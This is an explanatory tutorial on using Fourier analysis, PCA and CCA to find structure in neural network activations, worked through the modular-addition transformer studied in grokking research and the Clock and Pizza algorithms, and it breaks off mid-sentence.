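# Fourier analysis, PCA and CCA as tools for finding structure in neural network activations

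## What the three tools are applied to, and what can be claimed from them

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are right. The people who build a network can therefore know how it was trained without knowing how it gets its answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how networks get their answers. Much of this work starts by recording the intermediate numbers a network produces and looking for structure in them.

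Three methods for that search are older than modern networks. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) finds patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds what two sets of measurements have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions an early use of PCA by Jeffrey Elman, who applied it in 1991 to a small network that processed sentences one word at a time, to follow how its internal state changed from word to word. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers doing this kind of work hope that structure in the recorded numbers corresponds to the structure of the computation. It may not, because numbers can fall into a neat pattern that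 plays no part in how the network reaches its answer.

### Activations and the parts of a transformer

An activation is a number that one part of a network produces for one input. In the simplest networks, these parts are neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and a layer of width d produces d activations per input. These activations can be treated as a list of d numbers or as a point in d-dimensional space.

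Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding is a table with one vector of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the computation at each position in the text begins from the vector of the token there. After that, each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Layers come in two kinds:

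- An attention layer moves information between positions. It has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give to each position, forms a weighted mixture of what it extracts from their vectors, and adds the result to the stream.
- An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies ReLU or a similar function to each of the resulting neurons, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

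At the end a last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. If we leave out a rescaling step that many transformers include, the residual stream after layer ℓ is just a sum:

h_ℓ = embedding + (outputs of all attention layers up to ℓ) + (outputs of all MLP layers up to ℓ)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and noted that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the network would behave exactly as before. So there is little point in asking what coordinate 17 of the stream means. Rotating the coordinates inside an MLP layer would change the result, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. To study the stream, researchers need methods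 whose findings don't change under rotation, and the DFT (with power summed over coordinates), PCA and CCA all qualify.

### A network that adds on a clock

The running example is modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with p = 113. The input is three tokens, "a b =", and the network has to output a + b mod 113 at the equals sign. The network has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and a residual stream of width 128. Training used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and after about 10,000 passes over that set, the network's accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

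This toy task is useful for three reasons. A researcher can run every possible input, so there is no sampling error. The inputs have a natural circular order, in which 112 is next to 0. And a correct answer doesn't show which method produced it. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 when necessary, while a network might store a table of answers or use a method nobody had thought of.

### The activation matrix

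The activation matrix X is an n × d table with one row for each of n inputs to the network. Each row holds the d activations that the input produces at a chosen place in the network. (Some works, including Barez and colleagues, use the transpose, which is d × n.) For the clock network, all 12,769 inputs give a 12,769 × 512 matrix at the MLP neurons and a 12,769 × 128 matrix at the residual stream above the equals sign. The embedding alone gives a 113 × 128 matrix, with one row per number. In a language model, the researcher can only use a sample of the possible inputs and has to choose a token position as well as a layer.

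From here on, we repeatedly use four ideas from linear algebra. We can illustrate them with a layer of two neurons whose activations on four inputs are (7, 4), (6, 5), (4, 1) and (3, 2).

Mean-centring subtracts each column's average, here 5 and 3, from every value in that column. The rows become (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). If the inputs are plotted as points, centring moves their mean to the origin, leaving only the differences between inputs.

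The covariance of two neurons is the average, over inputs, of the product of their centred activations. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. In the example, each variance is 2.5 and the covariance is 2. For d neurons, these values form a d × d matrix, C = XᵀX / n, which describes whether the cloud is round or stretched, and in which direction.

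A matrix generally both turns and stretches a vector, but it stretches an eigenvector without turning it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the cigar-shaped cloud of data, and each eigenvalue is the variance along that axis. In the example, the variance is 4.5 along the long axis, where both neurons rise equally, and 0.5 along the short axis, where one rises as the other falls. The long axis therefore accounts for 90% of the total variance of 5, although each neuron alone accounts for half.

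The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the same axes directly from the table. It writes the centred X as U S Vᵀ, a sum of simple patterns, the largest first. Each pattern is a list of n scores for the inputs, times a list of d weights for the neurons, times a size, the singular value. The lists of weights are the eigenvectors of C, and a singular value squared and divided by n is the matching eigenvalue. (In the example, the singular values are √18 and √2, and 18/4 = 4.5.) The SVD also gives the scores, so a researcher can plot where each input falls along each axis.

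Applied to an activation matrix, the Fourier transform tests whether activations are periodic in the input, meaning that they rise and fall at regular intervals as a goes from 0 to 112. PCA tests whether the variation in the same matrix is concentrated in a few directions out of d. CCA takes two activation matrices, from two networks or two layers, and finds which patterns across inputs they share.

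PCA finds the same directions if the rows of the activation matrix are shuffled, because the covariance matrix does not depend on the order of the inputs. Shuffling destroys a Fourier pattern, because regular intervals are only meaningful when the inputs are in order. CCA gives the same result if both matrices are shuffled in the same way, but not if only one is, because each row must correspond to the same input in both. To use the Fourier transform, the researcher must therefore choose an ordering of the inputs, which involves guessing what matters in the network's computation. PCA requires no such guess, but the researcher must work out afterwards what the directions mean.

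### Probes, ablation and patching

All three tools describe activations. Three further techniques connect the description to a property of the input or to the network's behaviour.

A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property from activations. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix and adds a constant, and the result is its prediction or, for a choice among categories, a score for each category. A flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, so Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works and comparing its performance with that of the same kind of probe trained on random labels.

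Ablation removes a component or direction to see what the network can no longer do. One can set the activations to zero, set them to their average over inputs, or remove only the part along one direction w by replacing h with h − (h·w / |w|²) w. The choice affects the measured result. When Nanda and colleagues cut the path by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP layer in their clock network, the network's loss (a measure of error) rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ with averages. Both losses are still very small. Accuracy did not change in either case, so they treated the path as unimportant.

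Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For example, we can run the clock network on 3 + 5, then on 10 + 5, replacing the activations thought to hold a in the second run with those from the first. If these activations do hold a, and the rest of the network gets a from them, the answer should change from 15 to 8. Patching tests a more specific prediction than ablation, because almost any damage can make a network less accurate, but few changes will make it give one particular wrong answer.

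### Four strengths of claim

Suppose a researcher has found a striking pattern in some activations. There are at least four things to say about it, each stronger than the one before:

1. Presence: the structure is there in the activations.
2. Readability: a given property of the input can be read from the structure.
3. Use: the network's output depends on the structure.
4. Algorithm: the network uses the structure in one particular procedure, with stated steps that combine in a stated way. This is a mechanistic claim in the full sense.

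A hypothetical network that adds hours on a 12-hour clock shows why none of these claims follows from the one before it. Its embedding places the hours on a ring, going round three times as they run from 0 to 11. The Fourier transform has a tall spike, and a plot of the plane containing the ring looks clean. But the twelve hours occupy only four points, with 0, 4 and 8 all at the same one, so no probe can read the hour from the ring, even though the structure is present.

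Now suppose the ring goes round once, so that each hour has its own position and a probe can read the hour perfectly. The network might still not use the ring. If every later weight that could read from the ring is zero, and the network takes the hour from a second copy elsewhere in the embedding, then deleting the ring changes none of the network's answers.

Finally, suppose the second copy is gone and the ring is connected. Deleting the ring now ruins the answers, and patching the point for 3 o'clock into a sum that began with 7 produces the answer for 3, so the network uses the ring. It might add angles, turning by a and then by b. Or it might have 144 neurons, one for each pair of hours, and use the position on the ring only as a label for looking up a stored answer. Both designs pass the ablation and patching tests. Telling them apart requires looking further into the network, for instance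 by knocking out single neurons. In the lookup design this spoils only one of the 144 sums, whereas in the design that adds angles it damages many. CCA on the embeddings would not help, since two networks, one of each design, could have identical rings and therefore perfect correlations.

The real clock network has something close to the idle ring. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies that stood out in its embedding, but only five appeared to matter later in the network. Because 113 is prime, a full ring at any one frequency gives all 113 numbers separate places, so a probe could in principle read the input a from the sixth frequency alone. But the map from the MLP neurons to the logits has no sizeable component at that frequency. This is decent but indirect evidence that the network doesn't use it. A more direct test would be to delete the sixth frequency from the embedding and see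 whether the answers change.

By themselves, the three tools support claims that a structure is present in the activations. Probes support claims that a property can be read from the activations, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe only as a source of hypotheses about what the network uses. Ablation and patching give evidence about what it uses. Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A probe may fail because it is too simple for the way the network stores the property. An ablation may change nothing because the network holds a second copy of the information, as Barez and colleagues point out. An ablation may also harm performance simply because it removes more than the researcher intended.

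There is no single test for a claim about the algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues judge such a hypothesis by whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour, and list ways to check. For example, researchers can use it to predict how a specific ablation will affect other components, or which unusual inputs will make the network fail. A demanding test is to build the supposed component by hand and substitute it for the original, as Nick Cammarata and colleagues did in 2020 with the curve detectors of an image network. An explanation can also be partly successful. According to Barez and colleagues, the set of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically explains 60–80% of its variance, so an undescribed second mechanism may also contribute.

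## The discrete Fourier transform over a cyclic group

For any whole number N, the numbers 0 to N − 1 form a cyclic group under addition modulo N, written Z_N. If we start at 0 and keep adding 1, we visit every element once and come back to 0. The inputs a and b of the clock network belong to Z_113.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of N values, one for each element of Z_N, as a sum of waves. These waves have a special relationship to addition, and the name for them is characters. A character is a function χ that sends each element to a point on the unit circle in the complex plane, in such a way that

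χ(a + b) = χ(a) χ(b)

A character maps each group element to a point on the unit circle. Adding two elements multiplies their points, which adds their angles.

There are exactly N characters of Z_N, as Conrad, in *Characters of Finite Abelian Groups*, proves in a few lines. Adding 1 to itself N times gives 0, and χ(0) has to be 1, so χ(1) multiplied by itself N times must also be 1. Only N points on the circle have this property. They lie at the angles 2πk/N for k = 0, 1, ..., N − 1, and once we choose one of them for χ(1), the rule above fixes all the other values. The k-th character is

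χ_k(j) = e^(2πijk/N) = cos(2πjk/N) + i sin(2πjk/N)

where k is the frequency, the number of times the wave goes round as j runs through the group. The DFT of a list f has one coefficient for each character, and the inverse transform rebuilds the list from the coefficients:

f̂(k) = Σ_j f(j) e^(−2πijk/N)

f(j) = (1/N) Σ_k f̂(k) e^(2πijk/N)

The inverse works because the characters are orthogonal. If we multiply one character by the complex conjugate of another and sum over the group, we get N when the two are the same and 0 when they differ.

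Activations are real numbers, so their Fourier coefficients at k and N − k are complex conjugates and hold the same information. We can therefore replace the two complex waves at these frequencies with a cosine wave cos(w_k j) and a sine wave sin(w_k j), where w_k = 2πk/N. On Z_113 this gives a constant and 56 cosine–sine pairs, 113 waves in all. When N is even there is one more wave, at frequency N/2, which alternates between +1 and −1 and has no sine partner. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, writes these waves as the rows of a 113 × 113 matrix F, so taking the transform means multiplying by F. With its rows scaled to length 1, F only rotates (and perhaps reflects) the space of lists. Every list of 113 numbers has a Fourier expansion, so having one is not evidence of structure, but an expansion in which a few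 frequencies hold most of the power might be.

### From power to shares of variance

Parseval's identity makes "most of the power" precise:

Σ_j |f(j)|² = (1/N) Σ_k |f̂(k)|²

The k = 0 term on the right comes entirely from the mean of the list. The other terms add up to N times its variance, so each frequency accounts for a definite share:

share(k) = (|f̂(k)|² + |f̂(N − k)|²) / Σ_{m≠0} |f̂(m)|²

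(At frequency N/2 the numerator has only one term.)

A neuron with activations (2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1) on the eight elements of Z_8 has the form 1 + cos(2π·2j/8), a constant plus a wave that completes two cycles. Its only nonzero coefficients are f̂(0) = 8 and f̂(2) = f̂(6) = 4. The squared activations sum to 12, which equals the sum of the squared coefficients divided by 8, (64 + 16 + 16)/8. The constant contributes 8 of the 12, and frequency 2, counted with its mirror image 6, contributes the other 4. Since variance excludes the constant, frequency 2 accounts for 100% of the variance.

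Leaving the constant in would have lowered that figure to a third, but in other calculations it raises the result. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, subtract the mean before calculating variance explained. They point out that ReLU neurons can't go below zero and so have a positive mean, which would inflate every figure if the constant counted as part of the explanation.

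For a whole activation matrix with one row per element of the group, the procedure is:

1. Put the rows in the order of the group, so that row j belongs to input j.
2. Subtract each column's mean.
3. Transform each column along the input index, by multiplying the matrix by F from the left. The result has one row per wave and one column per neuron.
4. Square the entries and add them up across columns, and then across the cosine and sine rows of each frequency.
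5. Divide by the total, which gives each frequency's share of the variance.
6. Compare the shares with those from data that have no periodic structure.

Nanda and colleagues found the six frequencies in their network's embedding in much this way, though they plotted the square root of the power. On that scale, a frequency with a hundredth of another's power is a tenth as tall, so shares of variance are usually more uneven than they look on such a plot.

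Step 4 discards phase, the position at which a wave peaks. Shifting every neuron's list cyclically by one place leaves the power spectrum unchanged. To find which inputs a neuron responds to most, a researcher needs the separate cosine and sine coefficients.

### The same numbers in another order

Swapping the first two values of the example changes the neuron's values to (1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1). The mean, variance and total power stay the same, but the spectrum changes.

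| Frequency (with mirror image) | Share, original order | Share, first two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (7) | 0% | 3.7% |
| 2 (6) | 100% | 62.5% |
| 3 (5) | 0% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 12.5% |

In the second row, the swap subtracts 1 at position 0 and adds 1 at position 1. This changes the coefficient at frequency 2 from 4 to 4 − 1 + e^(−iπ/2) = 3 − i, whose squared size is 10. The mirror-image frequency contributes another 10, and 20 out of a non-constant total of 32 is 62.5%. The spectrum therefore depends on the order of the inputs as well as on the activations.

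Some reorderings do much less damage. Suppose we read the inputs of Z_113 in steps of 8, as 0, 8, 16 and so on, wrapping around at 113. Because 8 and 113 are coprime (they share no factor greater than 1), we visit every number once. A wave of frequency k in the old order has frequency 8k, modulo 113, in the new one. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues' network uses (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) become 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36, after we replace any number above 56 with its mirror image. The five spikes move but keep their heights. The same holds for any step coprime to N.

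The labels on the frequencies are therefore partly a convention. Conrad notes that matching a cyclic group to its characters requires choosing a generator (an element that, added to itself repeatedly, reaches all the others), and that the matching depends on this choice. On Z_113 every element except 0 is a generator. Multiplying every element by 8 reorders the group but preserves addition, since 8a + 8b = 8(a + b), so nothing in the task makes frequency 14 "faster" than frequency 1. It would be a mistake to read a low frequency in such a network as coarse information about the size of a number and a high one as fine detail.

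### How tall a spike has to be

A 62.5% share at one frequency is close to worthless as evidence on eight inputs, because it often arises by chance. The values 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 can be arranged in 420 different orders, and in 180 of them (43%) some frequency has a share of 62.5% or more. A share of 100% occurs in only 4 orders, which are the original list and its shifts by one, two and three places.

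This is a small null spectrum, the range of spectra that appears when the structure in question is absent. Larger groups need one as well. For pure noise on 113 inputs, each of the 56 frequencies has an expected share of 1/56, or 1.8%. But researchers look at the tallest spike, and for a single neuron with Gaussian noise, its expected share is 8.2%, more than four times the average. Summing over many independent columns evens out the shares, and with 128 columns the tallest is typically a little over 2%.

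The columns of a trained network are rarely independent, though. If 128 columns vary in only a few directions, the noise averages out much less, and a null that assumes independence will set the threshold too low and produce false positives. Shuffling the rows of the matrix avoids this problem because it changes only the order of the inputs and exactly preserves the columns' variances and correlations. One shuffles the rows, using the same order for every column, computes the spectrum, records its tallest spike, and repeats this about a thousand times.

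Counting spikes is also difficult because one periodic pattern can produce several. One of Conrad's examples, the list (5, 3, 1, 1, 5, 3, 1, 1) on Z_8, repeats twice and has 91% of its power at frequency 2 and 9% at frequency 4. Frequency 4 is a harmonic, a multiple of the basic frequency that appears because the repeating shape is not a perfect cosine. Non-linear functions such as ReLU create harmonics by distorting cosines. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found power at four frequencies just before a layer's non-linear function and at many more just after it. Two spikes at k and 2k may therefore be one feature, and the count can depend on whether the researcher recorded the activations before or after the non-linearity.

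At the other extreme, a neuron that is active for only one input has equal power at every frequency, so a table of stored answers built from such neurons would show no spikes in its spectrum, however well it worked. Conrad proves a general trade-off: the number of inputs at which a list is non-zero, times the number of frequencies at which its transform is non-zero, is at least N.

### Leakage, and axes that are not circles

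The DFT on N values has only whole-number frequencies, so a wave matches one of them exactly only if it completes a whole number of cycles over the N values. If a wave completes 11.3 cycles, its power leaks into nearby frequencies.

Suppose a network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a ring by their last digit, so that every ten numbers make one turn. The 113 numbers make 11.3 turns, so about 74% of the power is at frequency 11, about 14% is at frequency 12, and the rest is spread over the frequencies on both sides. The numbers 0 to 99 make exactly ten turns, so all the power is at frequency 10. Leakage is worst when a wave is halfway between two frequencies. Each then has about 41% of the power, and one feature can look like two. Leakage can also be mild enough to leave the pattern readable. Conrad gives an example in which the four values 1, 8, 19, 17 repeat along Z_45. Although 4 does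 not divide 45, the transform has peaks at 0, 11, 22, 23 and 34, close to the multiples of 45/4 = 11.25, and each peak is at least three times as high as the values around it.

Leakage occurs because the transform treats the list as if it repeated forever. The last value then sits next to the first, and a wave that stops mid-cycle has a jump between them. Smith's *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications* describes that jump as a source of new energy across the whole spectrum. The usual remedy in audio is a window, which fades the signal to zero at both ends. It reduces leakage into distant frequencies but widens the central peak. A window would be a mistake for activations on a true cyclic group, because a circle has no ends. It makes sense only when the inputs are part of a longer line, such as the numbers a language model reads.

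Inputs on a line can also cause a worse error by making a non-periodic neuron look periodic. For example, if a neuron's activation equals the input number, from 0 to 112, its spectrum has a spike at frequency 1 with 61% of the variance, and another 15% at frequency 2. This happens because the transform joins the ends of the line, which turns it into a sawtooth. The shuffling test does not catch the error, because shuffling removes the spike. The test only checks whether order matters, and order matters here even though there is no cycle. A better null keeps the trend, for example by using random smooth curves instead of shuffled rows. One can also compare the step from 112 to 0 with the step from 0 to 1. The two are equally long on a real ring, but on the straight line the first is 112 times as long.

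Some axes have no meaningful order. The numbering of neurons in an MLP layer is arbitrary, as are the index numbers of words in a vocabulary. If we transformed an activation matrix along its columns instead of its rows, we would get a spectrum over neurons, but renumbering the neurons (with their weights) would give the same network a different spectrum. The transform also needs a row for every input. If a researcher has activations for only 80 of the 113 inputs, the waves are no longer orthogonal on those 80, and power from one frequency shows up at others. Kim and colleagues mention as a drawback that the method needs the full set of classes.

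### Two inputs at once

Most activations in the clock network depend on both a and b, so each neuron gives a 113 × 113 table of values instead of a list. The characters for pairs are products of the characters for single numbers, as University of Pennsylvania's *Discrete Fourier Analysis* sets out, and the two-dimensional DFT is

f̂(k, l) = Σ_a Σ_b f(a, b) e^(−2πi(ka + lb)/N)

In practice, one applies F along the a axis and then along the b axis. In the real basis, this gives 12,769 coefficients for three kinds of terms: a constant, waves in a or b alone such as cos(w_k a), and products such as cos(w_k a) sin(w_l b).

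A function of the sum a + b has a very sparse transform. The addition formulas of trigonometry are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

so a wave in a + b needs two of the 12,769 terms, and both are products of waves at the same frequency w. The complex form makes it clear why no other frequency comes in. If f(a, b) = g(a + b), we can substitute s = a + b in the double sum and get

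f̂(k, l) = Σ_s g(s) e^(−2πils/N) × Σ_a e^(−2πi(k − l)a/N)

The last factor is the sum of a character over the whole group, which is N when k = l and zero otherwise. Any function of a + b therefore has all its power on the diagonal k = l. A product of waves at two different frequencies lies off the diagonal, so it cannot contribute to a function of a + b.

A neuron can have high power in products of one frequency without depending on the sum a + b. A wave in the difference a − b contains the same products with different signs: cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) + sin(wa) sin(wb). The product cos(wa) cos(wb) alone is the average of cos(w(a + b)) and cos(w(a − b)). Squaring the real coefficients removes the signs that distinguish the sum from the difference, so one has to look at the coefficients themselves. Kim and colleagues examined these coefficients in a network that generates an image of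 the letter standing for a + b mod 23. For one direction in its activations, the largest coefficients were 138,910 on cos(w₁a) cos(w₁b) and −139,849 on sin(w₁a) sin(w₁b). Their sizes differ by less than 1% and their signs are opposite, as expected for cos(w₁(a + b)).

### Groups in which order matters

Addition in Z_N is commutative, meaning that a + b = b + a. Many groups lack this property, including the group of symmetries of an equilateral triangle. This group has six elements: three rotations (including the rotation by 0°) and three reflections. Rotating the triangle by 120° and then reflecting it gives a different result from doing the same reflection first and then the rotation.

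Characters fail here because their values are ordinary numbers, so χ(a)χ(b) always equals χ(b)χ(a). The triangle group has only two characters. One is constant and the other is +1 on turns and −1 on flips, so each has the same value on every turn. The problem also follows from a more general definition in lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where a Fourier transform is a linear map that preserves total power and turns convolution into ordinary multiplication. (If f and g hold the probabilities of each value of a and of b, their convolution holds the probabilities of each value of a + b.) In a non-commutative group, the convolution of f with g can differ from that of g with f, but multiplying numbers gives the same result in either order.

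Matrix multiplication can depend on the order of the factors. A representation of a group assigns to each element g an invertible d × d matrix ρ(g), with ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). It is irreducible if no smaller nonzero subspace, such as a line inside a plane, is mapped into itself by all the matrices. Irreducible representations, or irreps, take the role of waves, and every representation of a finite group is a combination of them. For the triangle, the irreps are the two characters and the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect it. Each of the four entries in those matrices varies with g, giving a list of six values, one for each symmetry. Together with the two characters, that makes 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 lists, and any function on the group can be written as a combination of them.

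Over the real numbers, the irreps of Z_N are the constant, the alternating ±1 wave when N is even, and, for each frequency 0 < k < N/2, the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate the plane by w_k j. The entries of these matrices are cos(w_k j) and ±sin(w_k j). Chughtai and colleagues therefore regard a Fourier frequency as a special case of an irrep.

As before, they write out the d² matrix entries of each irrep as lists over the group, make these lists orthogonal and of length 1, project the columns of the activation or weight matrix onto them, and compute the share of the total that the projection captures. The chance level varies between irreps. In an untrained network, an irrep of dimension d explains about d²/|G| of an embedding, where |G| is the number of elements in the group. (For the rotations of Z_N it is 2/N, because their four entries contain only two different waves.) The group of all 120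 ways to reorder five objects has irreps of dimension 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The chance level is 36/120, or 30%, for the six-dimensional irrep and 0.8% for a one-dimensional one. When Chughtai and colleagues trained a network on this group, a one-dimensional irrep accounted for only 7% of the first input's embedding, but that is eight times its chance level.

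## Recovering the algorithm for modular addition from its frequencies

The five key frequencies of the clock network show which waves it uses, but not how it gets from those waves to an answer. Nanda and colleagues proposed a complete procedure, compared each step with the weights and activations, and then altered the network to test whether the procedure accounted for its performance.

### From the embedding to the logits

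They call the procedure Fourier multiplication. For each key frequency k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), with w = 2πk/113, it has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), so each number becomes a point on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these waves and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights form cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). This step is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and the weights can store them.
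4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. In exact arithmetic a single frequency would be enough, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, a candidate off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a whole turn. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. If all five cosines have equal weight, their sum is 5 at the right answer and at most 2.6 elsewhere.

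Step 2 needs a non-linear operation, since no weighted sum of waves in a and waves in b contains a product of the two. Attention can supply one. At the equals sign, each head divides almost all of its attention between a and b, and the share that goes to a is close to

A = 0.5 + γ(cos(wa + θ) − cos(wb + θ))

with one frequency and constants γ and θ for each head. This formula explains 98–99% of the variance in every head's attention. The head then outputs A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b), where v(a) is whatever it extracts from a's vector. Suppose that θ = 0 and v(a) = sin(wa). The terms that mix a and b are then −γ(sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)), which is −γ sin(w(a + b)). Two of the four heads multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and extract nearly the same thing, so their products cancel and together they output v(a)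 + v(b), with all five frequencies in it.

In the MLP layer, 433 of the 512 neurons have over 85% of their variance explained by sines and cosines of a single frequency and their pairwise products. The matrix that maps these neurons to the logits could have a rank of up to 113, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto the direction that sets the coefficient of cos(w₁₄c) in the logits. The two largest terms were 44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) and −43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b), whose coefficients are nearly equal and opposite, as they would be in a multiple of cos(w₁₄(a + b)). That cosine alone explains 93.2% of the variance along this direction, and the corresponding sines and cosines explain up to 98.2% along the others. Five cosines of the form cos(wₖ(a + b −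 c)), one for each key frequency, explain 95% of the variance of the logits.

These fits describe the activations. To find out whether the network depends on what they describe, Nanda and colleagues edited it at several points.

| Edit | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b, at key frequencies, in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
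| Keep only the ten output directions of the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the trained network does worse than guessing uniformly. Several edits that remove everything else lower the loss, which suggests that the remainder is noise. The edits to the MLP activations are stronger evidence than the edits to the logits, because deleting a frequency from the logits changes the answer directly and tells us little about how the network arrived at it.

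Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Removing a network's key frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11. The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, for addition mod 31, networks trained with standard backpropagation needed an average of 6.7 frequencies, taken strongest first, to recover 95% of their test accuracy, while networks trained with another rule, DFC, needed 9.3.

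### Watching the circuit form

The clock network got every training example right long before it could answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump in test accuracy grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation of the network to build two measures of what happened between those two points in training.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do using Fourier multiplication alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies, so they can still be recovered after that deletion, and excluded loss stays low while the network relies on them.

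For the first 1,400 passes over the training data, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was therefore already replacing its memorised answers with Fourier multiplication. Test loss dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the squared weights also fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay, which constantly pulled all weights towards zero during training, removed the memorised answers once the network no longer needed them.

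Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the most complete demonstration of measures of this kind, but point out that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. This limitation applies here because no one knew the five key frequencies until training was over. Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, but they still could not predict when the jump would come.

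### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, mod 59. One kind had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gave a and b equal weight whatever their values. Both placed the numbers on circles in their embeddings, with almost all of each leading direction's variance at one frequency. The two kinds worked differently, but their embedding spectra did not show this.

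The network with ordinary attention behaves like the procedure above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with constant attention follows another procedure, the Pizza, which starts by adding the two points on the circle:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

Half of this sum is the midpoint of the two points, which lies at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 5 and 7 + 11 both equal 6 modulo 12, but the midpoint of 1 and 5 is halfway from the centre to 3 o'clock, and the midpoint of 7 and 11 is halfway to 9 o'clock. All pairs whose sum is 6 have their midpoints on the line from 3 to 9, so the network has to identify the line regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on.

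Absolute values do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t, with an error of at most 0.17. If we set t = w(a + b)/2, we get

|cos(wa) + cos(wb)|/2 − |sin(wa) + sin(wb)|/2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

and turning the circle by 45° before taking absolute values gives the matching sine. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output weights then work as they do in the Clock. The logits differ by one factor:

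Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor doesn't depend on the details of the circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of the four input waves that treats a and b alike has cos(w(a − b)/2) as a factor. This factor also limits the Pizza algorithm, because it is zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre and the network cannot tell an answer of 8 from an answer of 10. When p is an odd prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it.

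The two procedures make different predictions, which Zhong and colleagues tested with several measurements:

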